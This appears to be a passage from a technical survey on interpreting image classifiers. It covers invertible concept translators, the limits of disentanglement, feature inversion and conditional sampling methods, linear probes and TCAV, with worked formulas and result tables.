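The split of the 64 outputs has to be fixed before training. Esser and colleagues base it on how similar the classifier's own activations are within a pair. If two pictures share a colour and the classifier registers colour, their hidden vectors should be correlated. The printed score for concept F adds up the correlations of all N entries:

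s_F = Σᵢ Cov(zᵃᵢ, zᵇᵢ) / √( Var(zᵃᵢ) · Var(zᵇᵢ) )

The residual factor gets the highest possible score, N. A softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, then sets the size of each factor, rounded down:

N_F = ⌊ N · exp(s_F) / Σ_k exp(s_k) ⌋

The score stands in for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two jointly normal variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − r²). This grows without limit as r approaches 1, so the correlation is only a rough substitute.

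On ColorMNIST, an autoencoder reportedly has 12 dimensions for digit and 19 for colour, while the classifier has 22 for digit and 11 for colour. This difference makes sense because an autoencoder has to reproduce the colour, which a digit classifier can ignore.

The printed formula can't produce these numbers. With N = 64, the residual's score is 64. If the digit pairs had an average correlation of 0.67, their score would be about 43, and the digit factor's share would be e^−21 times the residual's, which rounds down to zero dimensions. To get 11 dimensions when the residual gets 31, the colour factor would need a score of 64 + log(11/31), or about 63. That would require an average correlation of 0.98 between pictures that share only their colour, but Esser and colleagues describe the classifier as almost invariant to colour.

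Dividing every score by 64 solves the problem. The residual's score becomes 1, and scores of 0.67 for digit and 0 for colour give

e^0.67 ≈ 1.95,  e^0 = 1,  e^1 ≈ 2.72,  sum ≈ 5.67

64 × 1.95 / 5.67 ≈ 22.0  and  64 × 1 / 5.67 ≈ 11.3

Rounding down gives 22 and 11 dimensions, leaving 31 for the residual. The paper reports only the dimensions, so these scores are inferred from them.

The released code confirms the scale but uses a slightly different score. It divides the sum of all entries' covariances by the sum of their variances, so entries that vary more get more weight. For two entries with variances of 9 and 1 and correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the printed formula gives 1.0, or 0.5 after division by the number of entries, while the code gives (8.1 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.82. The code also gives the residual a fixed score of 1 and all leftover dimensions.

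If two pictures share only the concept, the covariance between their activations equals the variance that the concept explains. In that case, the code's score is the fraction of the layer's total variance that comes from differences in that concept. The table lists the scores that would produce each published split under the released code. The second row is the split that Esser and colleagues give for the autoencoder released with the code.

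| Network | Digit / colour / residual | Implied digit score | Implied colour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, in the paper | 12 / 19 / 33 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Autoencoder, as released | 13 / 17 / 34 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Classifier | 22 / 11 / 31 | 0.66 to 0.77 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

The digit accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance in the classifier's last hidden layer, and colour for at most an eighth. The digit explains just as little of the autoencoder's variance, yet the autoencoder can still redraw the digit. A layer can therefore contain a concept even if the concept's score is low, because the score only measures how much of the variance the concept accounts for.

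The softmax also prevents very small factors. With two named concepts and 64 dimensions, a concept that explains no variance still gets between 9 and 13 dimensions, depending on the other concept's score. The classifier's 11 dimensions for colour are in that range. If the layer had discarded colour completely, the invertible translator would have to fill those 11 entries with something else from z, such as handwriting style, and the label "colour" would be wrong. If the class scores then stayed the same when someone varied this factor, that would not be evidence about colour. Trying to predict the true colour from the 11 entries would show whether the label is justified.

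### Naming factors after training

Without pairs, the loss measures only how closely the outputs resemble independent draws from a standard normal, and a person has to work out afterwards what each output means. Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for unsupervised concept methods in general. These methods cover everything important in the feature space by design, but their concepts may be uninterpretable, and someone still has to label them.

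Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone can't identify the factors. Disentanglement means that each learned factor follows one true factor and no other. Let s = (s₁, …, s_d) be the true factors behind the pictures, with d > 1, and suppose they are independent, so that p(s) = Π p(sᵢ). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

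- f(s) has exactly the same distribution as s.
- Every entry of f(s) depends on every entry of s (∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

Pictures generated from s could also have come from f(s), with suitably adjusted rules for drawing them. It is therefore impossible to determine from the pictures alone which is the real set of factors. If a method that uses only pictures finds factors that match s, those factors are completely mixed with respect to f(s).

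For normal distributions, f can be a rotation, as in the argument about translators trained without pairs. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change. Suppose a picture shows a square whose size and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If we convert each value to the matching point of a normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back, the two new values are also independent and uniform. A square with size 0.5 and brightness 0.5 stays at (0.5, 0.5), but one with size 0.5 and brightness 0.84 becomes (0.24, 0.76), so changing only the brightness changes both new values.

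*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many pictures, so more data doesn't help. An assumption about both the method and the data can help. Real data may have structure that a particular kind of network happens to favour, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

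Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six kinds of variational autoencoder, six regularisation strengths for each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to identify the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. The experiment used small autoencoders and simple images, many of them synthetic, so it doesn't test invertible translators directly. But the rotation argument also applies to the pair-free translator, which therefore has the same difficulty.

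The beard direction that Esser and colleagues computed on CelebA avoids part of this problem. If someone rotates the translator's output, the direction rotates with it, and the edited picture stays the same. The method needs labels, though after training instead of before. The labels give a meaning to the direction but not to the translator's separate outputs.

### What pairs can guarantee

Shu and colleagues worked out what different kinds of pairs guarantee. In their account, a factor is disentangled if it is both consistent and restricted. A factor is consistent if its concept stays the same whenever the factor does, even when other factors change. It is restricted if changing the factor changes only that concept.

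Pairs that share a concept lead to consistency. Suppose a model generates pairs by drawing the digit factor once per pair and all other factors separately for each picture, and these pairs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The two pictures in a real pair always show the same digit, so the two in a generated pair must too, whatever values the other factors take. The digit shown therefore depends only on the digit factor.

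Even a perfect loss doesn't guarantee restriction, because swapping digit factors can still alter the handwriting. Suppose two entries of the residual factor stand for the slant and thickness of the strokes, and the translator is modified to reverse the sign of both entries for every 7 but no other digit. This doesn't change the loss, because the length of the residual vector and all volumes stay the same, and the loss never compares the residuals of the two pictures in these pairs. But if someone then changes the digit factor from 1 to 7 and keeps the residual fixed, a thin stroke leaning right becomes a thick stroke leaning left. In general, rotating the residual factor by an angle that depends on the digit doesn't change the loss.

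Write C(I) if the factors for a set of concepts I are consistent and R(I) if they are restricted. Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining guarantees, including these:

- C(I) is equivalent to R(everything except I).
- C(I) and C(J) together imply C(I ∪ J) and C(I ∩ J).
- If every single factor is consistent, every single factor is disentangled.

By the first rule, pairs that differ in only one concept make that concept's factor restricted. The sketch pairs are of this kind, so they support the claim that changing the roundness factor changes only roundness (or whatever the style transfer altered). But the same factor value could still mean "round" for a cat and "angular" for a dog. Pairs of different animals with equally round contours would rule this out.

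In ColorMNIST, the training pairs cover digit and colour, so under the rules both factors can be consistent, but neither is restricted. Recolouring the same picture would give pairs that differ only in colour, which would restrict the colour factor as well. This would be easy, but the released code never does it. The digit factor is harder to restrict, because that requires pairs of different digits in the same handwriting.

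The guarantees also depend on conditions that the 2020 translators only partly meet. Every concept must be exactly recoverable from the data, but colour isn't if the classifier has discarded it. The model must also reproduce the distribution of the pairs exactly. A digit has ten possible values, but the translator's digit factor follows a continuous normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, so the match can only be approximate. The results of Shu and colleagues are a good guide to which pairs to collect, but they don't guarantee that a particular trained translator is correct.

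### When concepts occur together

A made-up population shows how strongly correlated concepts can distort a direction such as the one for beards, which also changed the apparent gender. Suppose half the people are men, 40 percent of the men have beards and none of the women do. Everyone with a beard is then a man, whereas men make up only 37.5 percent of the people without one. If beard and gender each add a fixed shift to the translated vector, the difference between the two averages is

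beard direction = (beard shift) + 0.625 × (gender shift)

Moving far enough to add a full beard therefore also goes nearly two thirds of the way from the average woman to the average man. Comparing bearded men only with beardless men would remove the gender term, if the two groups didn't differ in anything else, such as age.

Training with pairs doesn't avoid the problem. In the same population, two faces matched on the beard label have the same gender in 62.5 percent of cases instead of 50 percent, but the loss treats their gender factors as unrelated. The assumption that all factors are independent is a more fundamental problem. If one factor alone determined the beard label and another, independent factor alone determined the gender label, the labels would be independent too, but in the photographs they aren't. So at least one factor must mean something other than its name, such as how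 bearded a face is compared with what is usual for its gender.

The definitions that Shu and colleagues use allow correlated concepts, because they resample the other concepts only in combinations that occur in the data. A guarantee based on these definitions therefore covers only those combinations. For example, if no woman in the data has a beard, a factor for beards and a factor for bearded men give identical results on every available picture.

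The cleanest results come from ColorMNIST, where random colouring removes this difficulty, but most photographs have it. It also affects methods other than invertible translators. Lee and colleagues show a hierarchy of classes obtained by clustering concept vectors from the last layer of a small ResNet, and it groups animals more by similar backgrounds than by how closely they are related.

### Whether people can use the factors

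Esser et al. and Rombach et al. support the names they give factors with decoded pictures, plots and measurements of network responses. Neither group tests whether other people can understand or use the factors. The human raters in *Network Dissection* judged whether a label described the image regions that activate a unit, which is easier than predicting what a classifier will do. Lee et al. exclude evaluation with people from their survey.

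A factor's entries have meaning only as a group, so a user would need help to read it. Esser and colleagues compress each factor to one dimension for plotting, and with autoencoders they can decode an edited vector into a picture. For a classifier, a user could look at the training pictures whose factor values are closest to those of a new picture. To test whether this works, an experimenter could ask participants to predict how the classifier's output changes when one factor changes, and compare their accuracy with that of people who see only the picture and the predicted class.

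## Recovering what a layer has discarded

Because of a layer's invariances, many pictures can share the same representation z. Feature inversion, which rebuilds a picture from z, therefore has many correct answers, and the layer has discarded whatever differs between them. Early methods returned one picture for each z, while later ones generate many so that a person can see which properties stay the same across them.

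### One picture for each representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for a picture directly. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the picture's representation was close to the target z₀:

x* = argmin_x  ‖Φ(x) − z₀‖² / ‖z₀‖² + λ R(x)

R(x) penalises pictures that look unnatural. One part keeps the pixel values in the usual range, and another discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The penalty is necessary because many pictures that look like noise have the same features as a photograph. The search can end at different pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five, all practically equivalent to the network, that were recovered from the 1,000 numbers AlexNet computes just before its class probabilities.

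Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a decoder g to predict the picture from z. They minimised the squared error, and the prediction that does this best is the average of all natural pictures that could have produced z:

g(z) = E[ x | Φ(x) = z ]

The average is sharp where those pictures agree and blurred where they differ, so the amount of blur shows how invariant the layer is. Even from AlexNet's last layer, the averages had the right colours and roughly the right positions for large objects. The pixel search had produced sharper pictures from the higher layers but lost colour and position. The decoder was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per picture instead of 6 seconds.

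The average of several pictures that share a representation z may not itself have representation z. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) measured both kinds of error in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They report the following errors for AlexNet's fc6, the first layer after the convolutions, as percentages of the average distance between two different test pictures.

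| Method | Error in pixels | Error in features |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained on pixels, features and realism | 55% | 48% |

The blurred average is the closest of the three to the original in pixels, yet its features are nearly as far off as those of a randomly chosen picture. The decoder in the last row is trained with two additional loss terms, one for differences in features and one from a second network that learns to tell decoded pictures from real ones. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the feature term, the pictures were still sharp but no longer showed the objects in the original.

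This decoder also returns only one picture for each z. Adding random noise as an input would not change that, because the training data pair each z with only one picture and the loss does not reward variety. Dosovitskiy and Brox left open the problem of sampling several pictures.

### Sampling pixel by pixel

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, solved it for small pictures by learning the whole distribution p(x | z). Their model draws one pixel value at a time, each depending on z and on the values already drawn:

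p(x | z) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z)

Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the real picture given its z. If red and green are equally likely given z, the best model samples each half the time, whereas the best prediction under squared error is a muddy average of the two.

The same loss also shows how much information a layer keeps. The mutual information between picture and representation is I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x | z), where the entropy H measures uncertainty. The average of −log p(x | z) under the model is never below the true H(x | z), so

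I(x; z) ≥ H(x) + average of log p(x | z)

A poor model makes this bound loose, so a low value can reflect the model as well as the layer.

Nash and colleagues applied this to small classifiers with two convolutional layers (conv1 and conv2) and a fully connected layer (fc3). On CIFAR-10, the visible variety of the samples increased most between conv2 and fc3, although colour survived even at fc3. The information bound, however, fell most between conv1 and conv2, where the samples still looked much like the originals, so a layer can discard a lot of information without discarding anything a person would name. They suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

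They also compared two convolutional networks trained on digits that had been shifted, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas. Only one took the maximum of each channel over the whole grid before fc3. Samples from this network showed the digit in different places but with the same style and rotation. The averaging decoder gave only a blur, which showed that position was lost but not that style was kept. The information bound was about 4.5 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) lower with pooling, enough to identify one of about 90 equally likely positions. Without pooling, fc3 still encoded the digit's position, and accuracy was 98.7 percent, compared with 98.9 percent with pooling.

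### An autoencoder and a conditional INN

Drawing pixels one at a time is slow for larger pictures. It also gives no separate code for what the layer discarded, so nobody can keep that part of a picture and change the rest. Rombach and colleagues address both problems by sampling a short code instead of pixels.

They first train an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses an image to a code z̄, and its decoder D reconstructs the image from that code. The code has 64 numbers for ColorMNIST and 128 for photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. The training doesn't involve the classifier, so they can use the same autoencoder for every layer and every classifier studied on the same data. This makes comparisons between layers fairer, since any weakness of the autoencoder affects all of them.

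The code z̄ contains both what the classifier's layer registers and what it ignores. A conditional INN, t, separates the two. For a given z, it maps z̄ to the invariance code v:

v = t(z̄ | z),  z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z)

It consists of 20 blocks like those of T, except that the small networks inside each coupling layer also receive z, after a shallow network H has brought it to a manageable size:

y₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂, H(z)) + m₁(h₂, H(z))

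The inverse works as before, because z is known in both directions. The map between z̄ and v is invertible for each fixed z, and z can have any size.

Training again uses maximum likelihood, with E and Φ frozen. The loss for one picture is

ℓ = ½ ‖t(E(x) | Φ(x))‖² − log |det t′(E(x) | Φ(x))| + constant

where t′ is the Jacobian with respect to z̄. This pushes v towards a standard normal distribution whatever the value of z, and so makes v independent of z. If v still contained something that could be predicted from z, t could use z to remove it and lower the loss.

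After training, drawing samples for a picture x takes four steps:

1. Compute z = Φ(x).
2. Draw v from a standard normal.
3. Compute z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z).
4. Decode D(z̄) to see the picture, and compute T(z̄) to read its factors.

Here the translator T is trained on the autoencoder's codes, so its factors describe a sampled picture. Comparing these factors across many draws of v shows which of them z determines.

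### A one-number example

Suppose z̄ and z are single numbers, each normally distributed with variance one, and their correlation is 0.6. The best t subtracts what z predicts and rescales the rest:

v = (z̄ − 0.6 z) / 0.8,  z̄ = 0.6 z + 0.8 v

The 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which gives v a variance of one. For z = 1, the sampled codes scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The samples would all coincide if the correlation were 1, because z would determine z̄ completely, while z would have no effect if the correlation were 0.

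Rombach and colleagues summarise this scatter as the share of variance due to invariances:

share = E_x′[ Var_v t⁻¹(v | Φ(x′)) ] / Var_{x,v} t⁻¹(v | Φ(x))

The numerator is the variance of the code when z stays fixed and only v changes, averaged over pictures. The denominator is the variance when both change. In the example, the share is 0.64 / 1, or 64 percent. The share is estimated from 10,000 samples.

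The length of v doesn't measure how much a layer has discarded, because an INN needs as many outputs as inputs. For photographs, v has 128 entries even at a layer that has discarded almost nothing. At such a layer, t⁻¹ shrinks the random draw to a small scatter around one code. Some scatter always remains because the encoder adds a little noise to every code. The share also depends on how the autoencoder divides its code among features. If background detail took up half the variance of z̄ and glasses one percent, losing the background would raise the share far more than losing the glasses.

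### What it means when a property stays or changes

On a first reading, z determines the properties that stay the same across samples, and the layer has discarded those that change. Rombach and colleagues illustrate this with SqueezeNet, a small classifier, at two points in its training on ColorMNIST. After 4,000 training steps, samples for a single picture showed different digits, so the layer did not yet determine the digit. After 36,000 steps, the digit stayed the same. When they held v fixed and changed the picture, the background colour at 4,000 steps changed with it, so z still carried the colour.

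A property that z encodes may still change across samples if t failed to learn how z encodes it, which makes the layer look more invariant than it is. A property may also stay the same when z doesn't encode it, either because the autoencoder can't draw it any other way or because images with other values are rare in the training data.

Drawing v from a standard normal distribution makes t⁻¹ produce codes that are likely in the training data, which excludes the noise-like pictures that a pixel search can find. Samples therefore show the layer's invariances only among ordinary pictures like those used for training, and can miss other pictures that the layer represents the same way as the original.

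### AlexNet and FaceNet in 2020

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with those of a decoder of the 2016 type, trained to turn AlexNet's representations into animal pictures. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), as in the earlier test of T⁻¹. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average image features of the real and the generated pictures and C₁ and C₂ their covariance matrices,

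FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2 (C₁C₂)^½ )

Two collections with the same averages and covariances have an FID of zero.

| AlexNet layer | Autoencoder with t | Decoder of the 2016 type |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 25.2 |
| fc6 | 24.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 27.2 |
| fc8 | 26.4 ± 0.4 | 36.1 |
| Output (class probabilities) | 27.4 ± 0.3 | 352.6 |

At fc6, the difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty. The gap widens with depth, as expected if a single prediction gets worse when it has to fill in more. But missing information can't explain the jump from 36.1 at fc8 to 352.6 at the class probabilities. The probabilities determine the fc8 scores up to an added constant, so apart from rounding, the two layers contain nearly the same information. The decoder probably failed to train on inputs that are mostly close to zero. Rombach and colleagues had re-implemented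 it with their own architecture, and Dosovitskiy and Brox describe rich texture, colour and position information even in predicted class probabilities. The table is good evidence that conditional sampling stays stable at deep layers, but weaker evidence about how much better it is than a well-tuned decoder.

Rombach and colleagues used the samples to examine FaceNet itself. They trained a separate t for each of several layers, drew 250 samples for each of 100 faces, and measured how much the pixels varied across the samples for one face. Invariance grew roughly exponentially with depth, and they take this as a sign that abstraction happens mainly in the deepest layers. The direction of the trend is more certain than the shape of the curve, which depends on which layers they chose and on measuring variance in pixels, where a change of pose counts for a lot because it moves every edge in the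 face.

The samples varied more and more in pose at deeper layers, as they should for a network that has to recognise a person from any angle. But glasses remained visible in the average of the samples at every layer, including the final embedding that FaceNet uses to compare faces. Rombach and colleagues call this a bias and a weakness, since people take their glasses off.

### Diffusion models conditioned on whole feature maps

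The 2020 autoencoder limits what samples can show, since 128 numbers can't hold all the detail of a photograph. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) replaces it with a pretrained diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise from a random array step by step. The model is MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion for 256 × 256 pixel pictures, and its weights stay frozen. A ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model, takes the classifier's features as input and adds its outputs to those of the frozen original.

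The features come from the last layer that still has a spatial grid. For ResNet-50, they form a 7 × 7 × 2048 array. FeatInv enlarges the grid to 32 × 32 positions, and a small convolutional network reduces the channels to the 320 that the diffusion model expects. The text prompt is the same for every picture and mentions no object. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards for each classifier, and using a different layer would require another run.

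Neukirch and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from the features of ImageNet photographs and ran them back through the classifier. The cosine similarity compares the features of the original and generated pictures at each grid position (1 means the same direction), and the table gives the median. A top-1 match means the classifier predicts the same class for both pictures. A top-5 match means the original's predicted class is among the five most likely for the generated picture. The pooled rows come from versions trained on features averaged over the grid.

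| Classifier | Features | Cosine similarity | Top-1 match | Top-5 match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | whole map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | whole map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

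ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. Pictures generated from their feature maps resembled the originals even in colour and fine detail, although nobody had trained these classifiers to preserve either. With ResNet-50, the content and layout were usually right, but colours and textures often differed. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the feature spaces themselves. Since the two newer classifiers also take larger input pictures, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

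FeatInv can also visualize changes to the features. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features for the indigo bunting, a blue bird, into three concepts and reduced one concept at a time to a quarter of its strength. They generated pictures from the original and the altered features with the same random seeds, so that any differences would come from the alteration. The regions that changed corresponded to the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. When they mixed the feature maps of two photographs, the cosine similarity between the requested and the obtained features was usually lowest for an equal mixture. This suggests that the average of two feature maps may not correspond to any natural picture, so a decoded mixture needs to be treated with caution.

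### The generator's habits and the classifier's

With all of these methods, a sample may look right because the generator has learned what pictures usually look like, and not because the information was in z. This objection is more serious when the generator is better. In a clear example from 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder on HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions, computed from greyscale pictures. The decoder produced colour pictures, often with the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. The features contained no colour, so the colour came entirely from the decoder's training data. Someone who saw only the decoded pictures could easily conclude that HOG encodes colour.

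Good image quality doesn't answer the objection, because FID compares collections of pictures without using z. A generator that drew realistic animals at random, regardless of z, could still score well. A better check is to run each sample back through the classifier and compare Φ(D(t⁻¹(v | z))) with z. Rombach and colleagues mention feeding edited pictures back into the classifier, but for the AlexNet samples they report only image quality.

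Nash and colleagues did make this comparison, by measuring the average distance between the features of an original and those of its samples. They used the closest picture in the training set as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, they found the following distances.

| Picture compared with the original | conv1 | conv2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest training picture | 0.041 | 0.096 | 0.528 |
| One random sample | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.739 |
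| Best of ten samples | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.579 |

In the convolutional layers, the samples are closer to the original than any training picture is. At fc3, a typical sample is about 40 percent farther from the original than the closest training picture, and even the best of ten samples is no closer than that picture. This is a demanding comparison, because the closest picture is chosen from the whole training set. Still, some of the variety in the fc3 samples must come from the generator's errors, so the samples make the layer look more invariant than it is.

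For FeatInv, the match in predicted class is less informative than it looks. Neukirch and colleagues also gave MiniSD only the name of a class, and ResNet-50 recognised the class in 68 percent of the resulting pictures. For pictures generated from ResNet-50's own feature maps, the top-1 match was 63 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses the true class and the second uses the classifier's prediction for the original. But they show that a generator can achieve such a match by drawing a typical member of the right class. For SwinV2, the figures are 72 percent with only the class name and 81 percent with feature maps, so the features contribute more there.

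A test across classifiers supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50's predictions matched for 77 percent of the pictures generated from SwinV2's features but only 63 percent of those generated from its own, so the pictures evidently don't just exploit the quirks of a single classifier. But a high match rate doesn't show that a picture captures anything specific to the classifier whose features produced it. Cosine similarity is a stricter measure, but interpreting 0.40 or 0.61 requires the value for another photograph of the same class, which Neukirch and colleagues don't give.

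The pooled results show that a generator can mislead by failing to use information the layer contains. ResNet-50 computes its class scores directly from the pooled averages, so these averages fully determine the predicted class. Yet only 22 percent of the pictures generated from them received that class. A researcher who looked only at the samples would see the class change from one to the next and wrongly conclude that the pooled layer had discarded it. Checking the pictures with the classifier reveals the failure, because their features have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to the requested ones.

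Running samples through the classifier works well for testing properties that vary between them. If two samples differ in colour and both have nearly the original z, the layer is insensitive to that difference. The check is less informative about properties that stay the same, because the generator may never have produced the alternative. For example, CelebA contains many photographs of the same celebrities, so t could learn that a particular person usually wears glasses and add them even if FaceNet's z contained only the person's identity. Every such sample might pass the check. Testing whether the layer is sensitive to glasses requires a picture of the same face without them. If its z is different, the layer is sensitive to glasses. Rombach and colleagues made such edits with their semantic factors, and FaceNet's embedding changed.

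### How much is really gone

Other work from 2025 addresses the same question with weaker generators or none. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) return to a decoder trained on squared error, now for vision transformers. They compare SigLIP, trained only to match pictures with texts, and SigLIP2, also trained to describe pictures and predict hidden parts of them. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings in CLIP or in SigLIP2 itself. The second measure could favour SigLIP2. The two networks have the same architecture and similar training data, so the training task probably explains most of the difference.

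Their colour experiment also helps show whether the colours in a reconstruction come from the features or are filled in by the generator. They took pairs of pictures that differed only in having red and blue swapped, and fitted one matrix Q that turns the features of the first into those of the second at every grid position. Q is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. Applying it twice restores the original features. When they applied Q to a picture's features and decoded the result, red and blue were swapped in the reconstruction. A generator that merely filled in the usual colours would have kept the sky blue. So for these networks, the colour in the reconstructions comes at least partly from the features.

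*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for pictures whose representation in one layer differs as much as possible from that of a reference picture, while a chosen unit in a later layer keeps responding. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in middle layers changed texture and colour, and in deep layers it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A unit can therefore be invariant to several kinds of change, and the kind a search finds depends on where the difference is measured.

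Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, question how much the layers discard. They added random noise to the features of 64 pictures, then recovered the pictures by pixel search. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, the recovery was still accurate when the correlation between the noisy and original features had dropped to 0.3. The same held for the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, both vision transformers here. A generator's knowledge of typical pictures can't explain the recovery, because they used no pretrained generator and repeated the experiment without the untrained network that they otherwise use to smooth the result.

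These layers evidently store the picture very redundantly, so two feature vectors with low similarity may still carry the same picture. This is another reason to interpret FeatInv's cosine similarities against a baseline. Variety among samples also doesn't prove that a lower or middle layer is invariant, because the generator may have missed information that a slower search can still find.

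## Linear, text-based and sparse translators

The invertible translator for ResNet-50's last hidden vector has about 302 million parameters and requires someone to supply pairs for every named factor. Much smaller translators can be used to answer many of the same questions if some loss of information is acceptable. Linear translators find one direction in z for each concept. Text-based translators map z into CLIP's space, where a name is enough to specify a concept. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, and a person names the entries afterwards.

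### Linear probes

The simplest translator is a linear classifier on top of one frozen layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call it a probe:

T(z) = softmax(Wz + b)

Training fits W and b to labels without changing the network. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions to get stuck in. Size is the main practical difficulty. The first layers of the classifier Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per picture, and one probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio used a fixed random subset of the numbers from those layers, and for ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over the grid.

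Their ResNet-50 probes predicted the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on validation pictures.

| Part of the network | Inputs to the probe | Error after its first block | Error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 blocks | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Next 4 blocks | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Next 6 blocks | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Last 3 blocks | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

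Later probes have more inputs, which could explain part of the improvement from one row to the next. But the error also falls within a row, where the number of inputs is constant, so depth matters too.

Each layer computes its output from the one before, so no layer can add information about the class. The error still falls because later layers arrange the information so that a weighted sum can pick it out. A probe measures how accessible a concept is to a linear map, so a high error doesn't show that the concept is absent. Nor does a low error prove that the network learned the concept during training. Alain and Bengio found that in a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, the error fell from 8 to 2 percent between the input and the hidden layers.

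Nothing ties a probe to the classifier's own classes. With labels for glasses or stripes, the same procedure gives a translator for those concepts.

### From a probe to TCAV

A probe shows that a layer contains a concept but not whether the classifier's output depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a test for this dependence. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the hidden vectors of the two sets. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written u here.

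The test then measures how the score of class k changes when z moves a tiny step along u:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [ Ψ_k(z + εu) − Ψ_k(z) ] / ε = ∇Ψ_k(z) · u

The gradient ∇Ψ_k(z) lists how fast the class score changes with each entry of z. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) gives the share of the class's pictures for which this sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k)

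A score of 1 for stripes and zebras means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in every zebra picture. A score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

Suppose a layer has two entries. The striped pictures average (2.0, 1.0) and the random ones (0.8, 0.1). The difference of the averages, which is a simple way to compute a CAV, is (1.2, 0.9). Scaled to length one, it is u = (0.8, 0.6). A different random set with the average (1.1, −0.2) would give u = (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra pictures then have these sensitivities:

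| Picture | Gradient | S with u = (0.8, 0.6) | S with u = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| C | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| D | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Only picture B changes sign, but the score drops from a fairly strong effect to none. The count also ignores size, so B's 0.10 affects it as much as A's 1.10.

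### The significance test

Even a CAV trained on two sets of random pictures may produce a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. The null hypothesis is that the average score is 0.5, and they halve the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a related version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

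Five runs with scores of 0.75, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75 have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.177. The test statistic is

t = (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.177 / √5) ≈ 3.16

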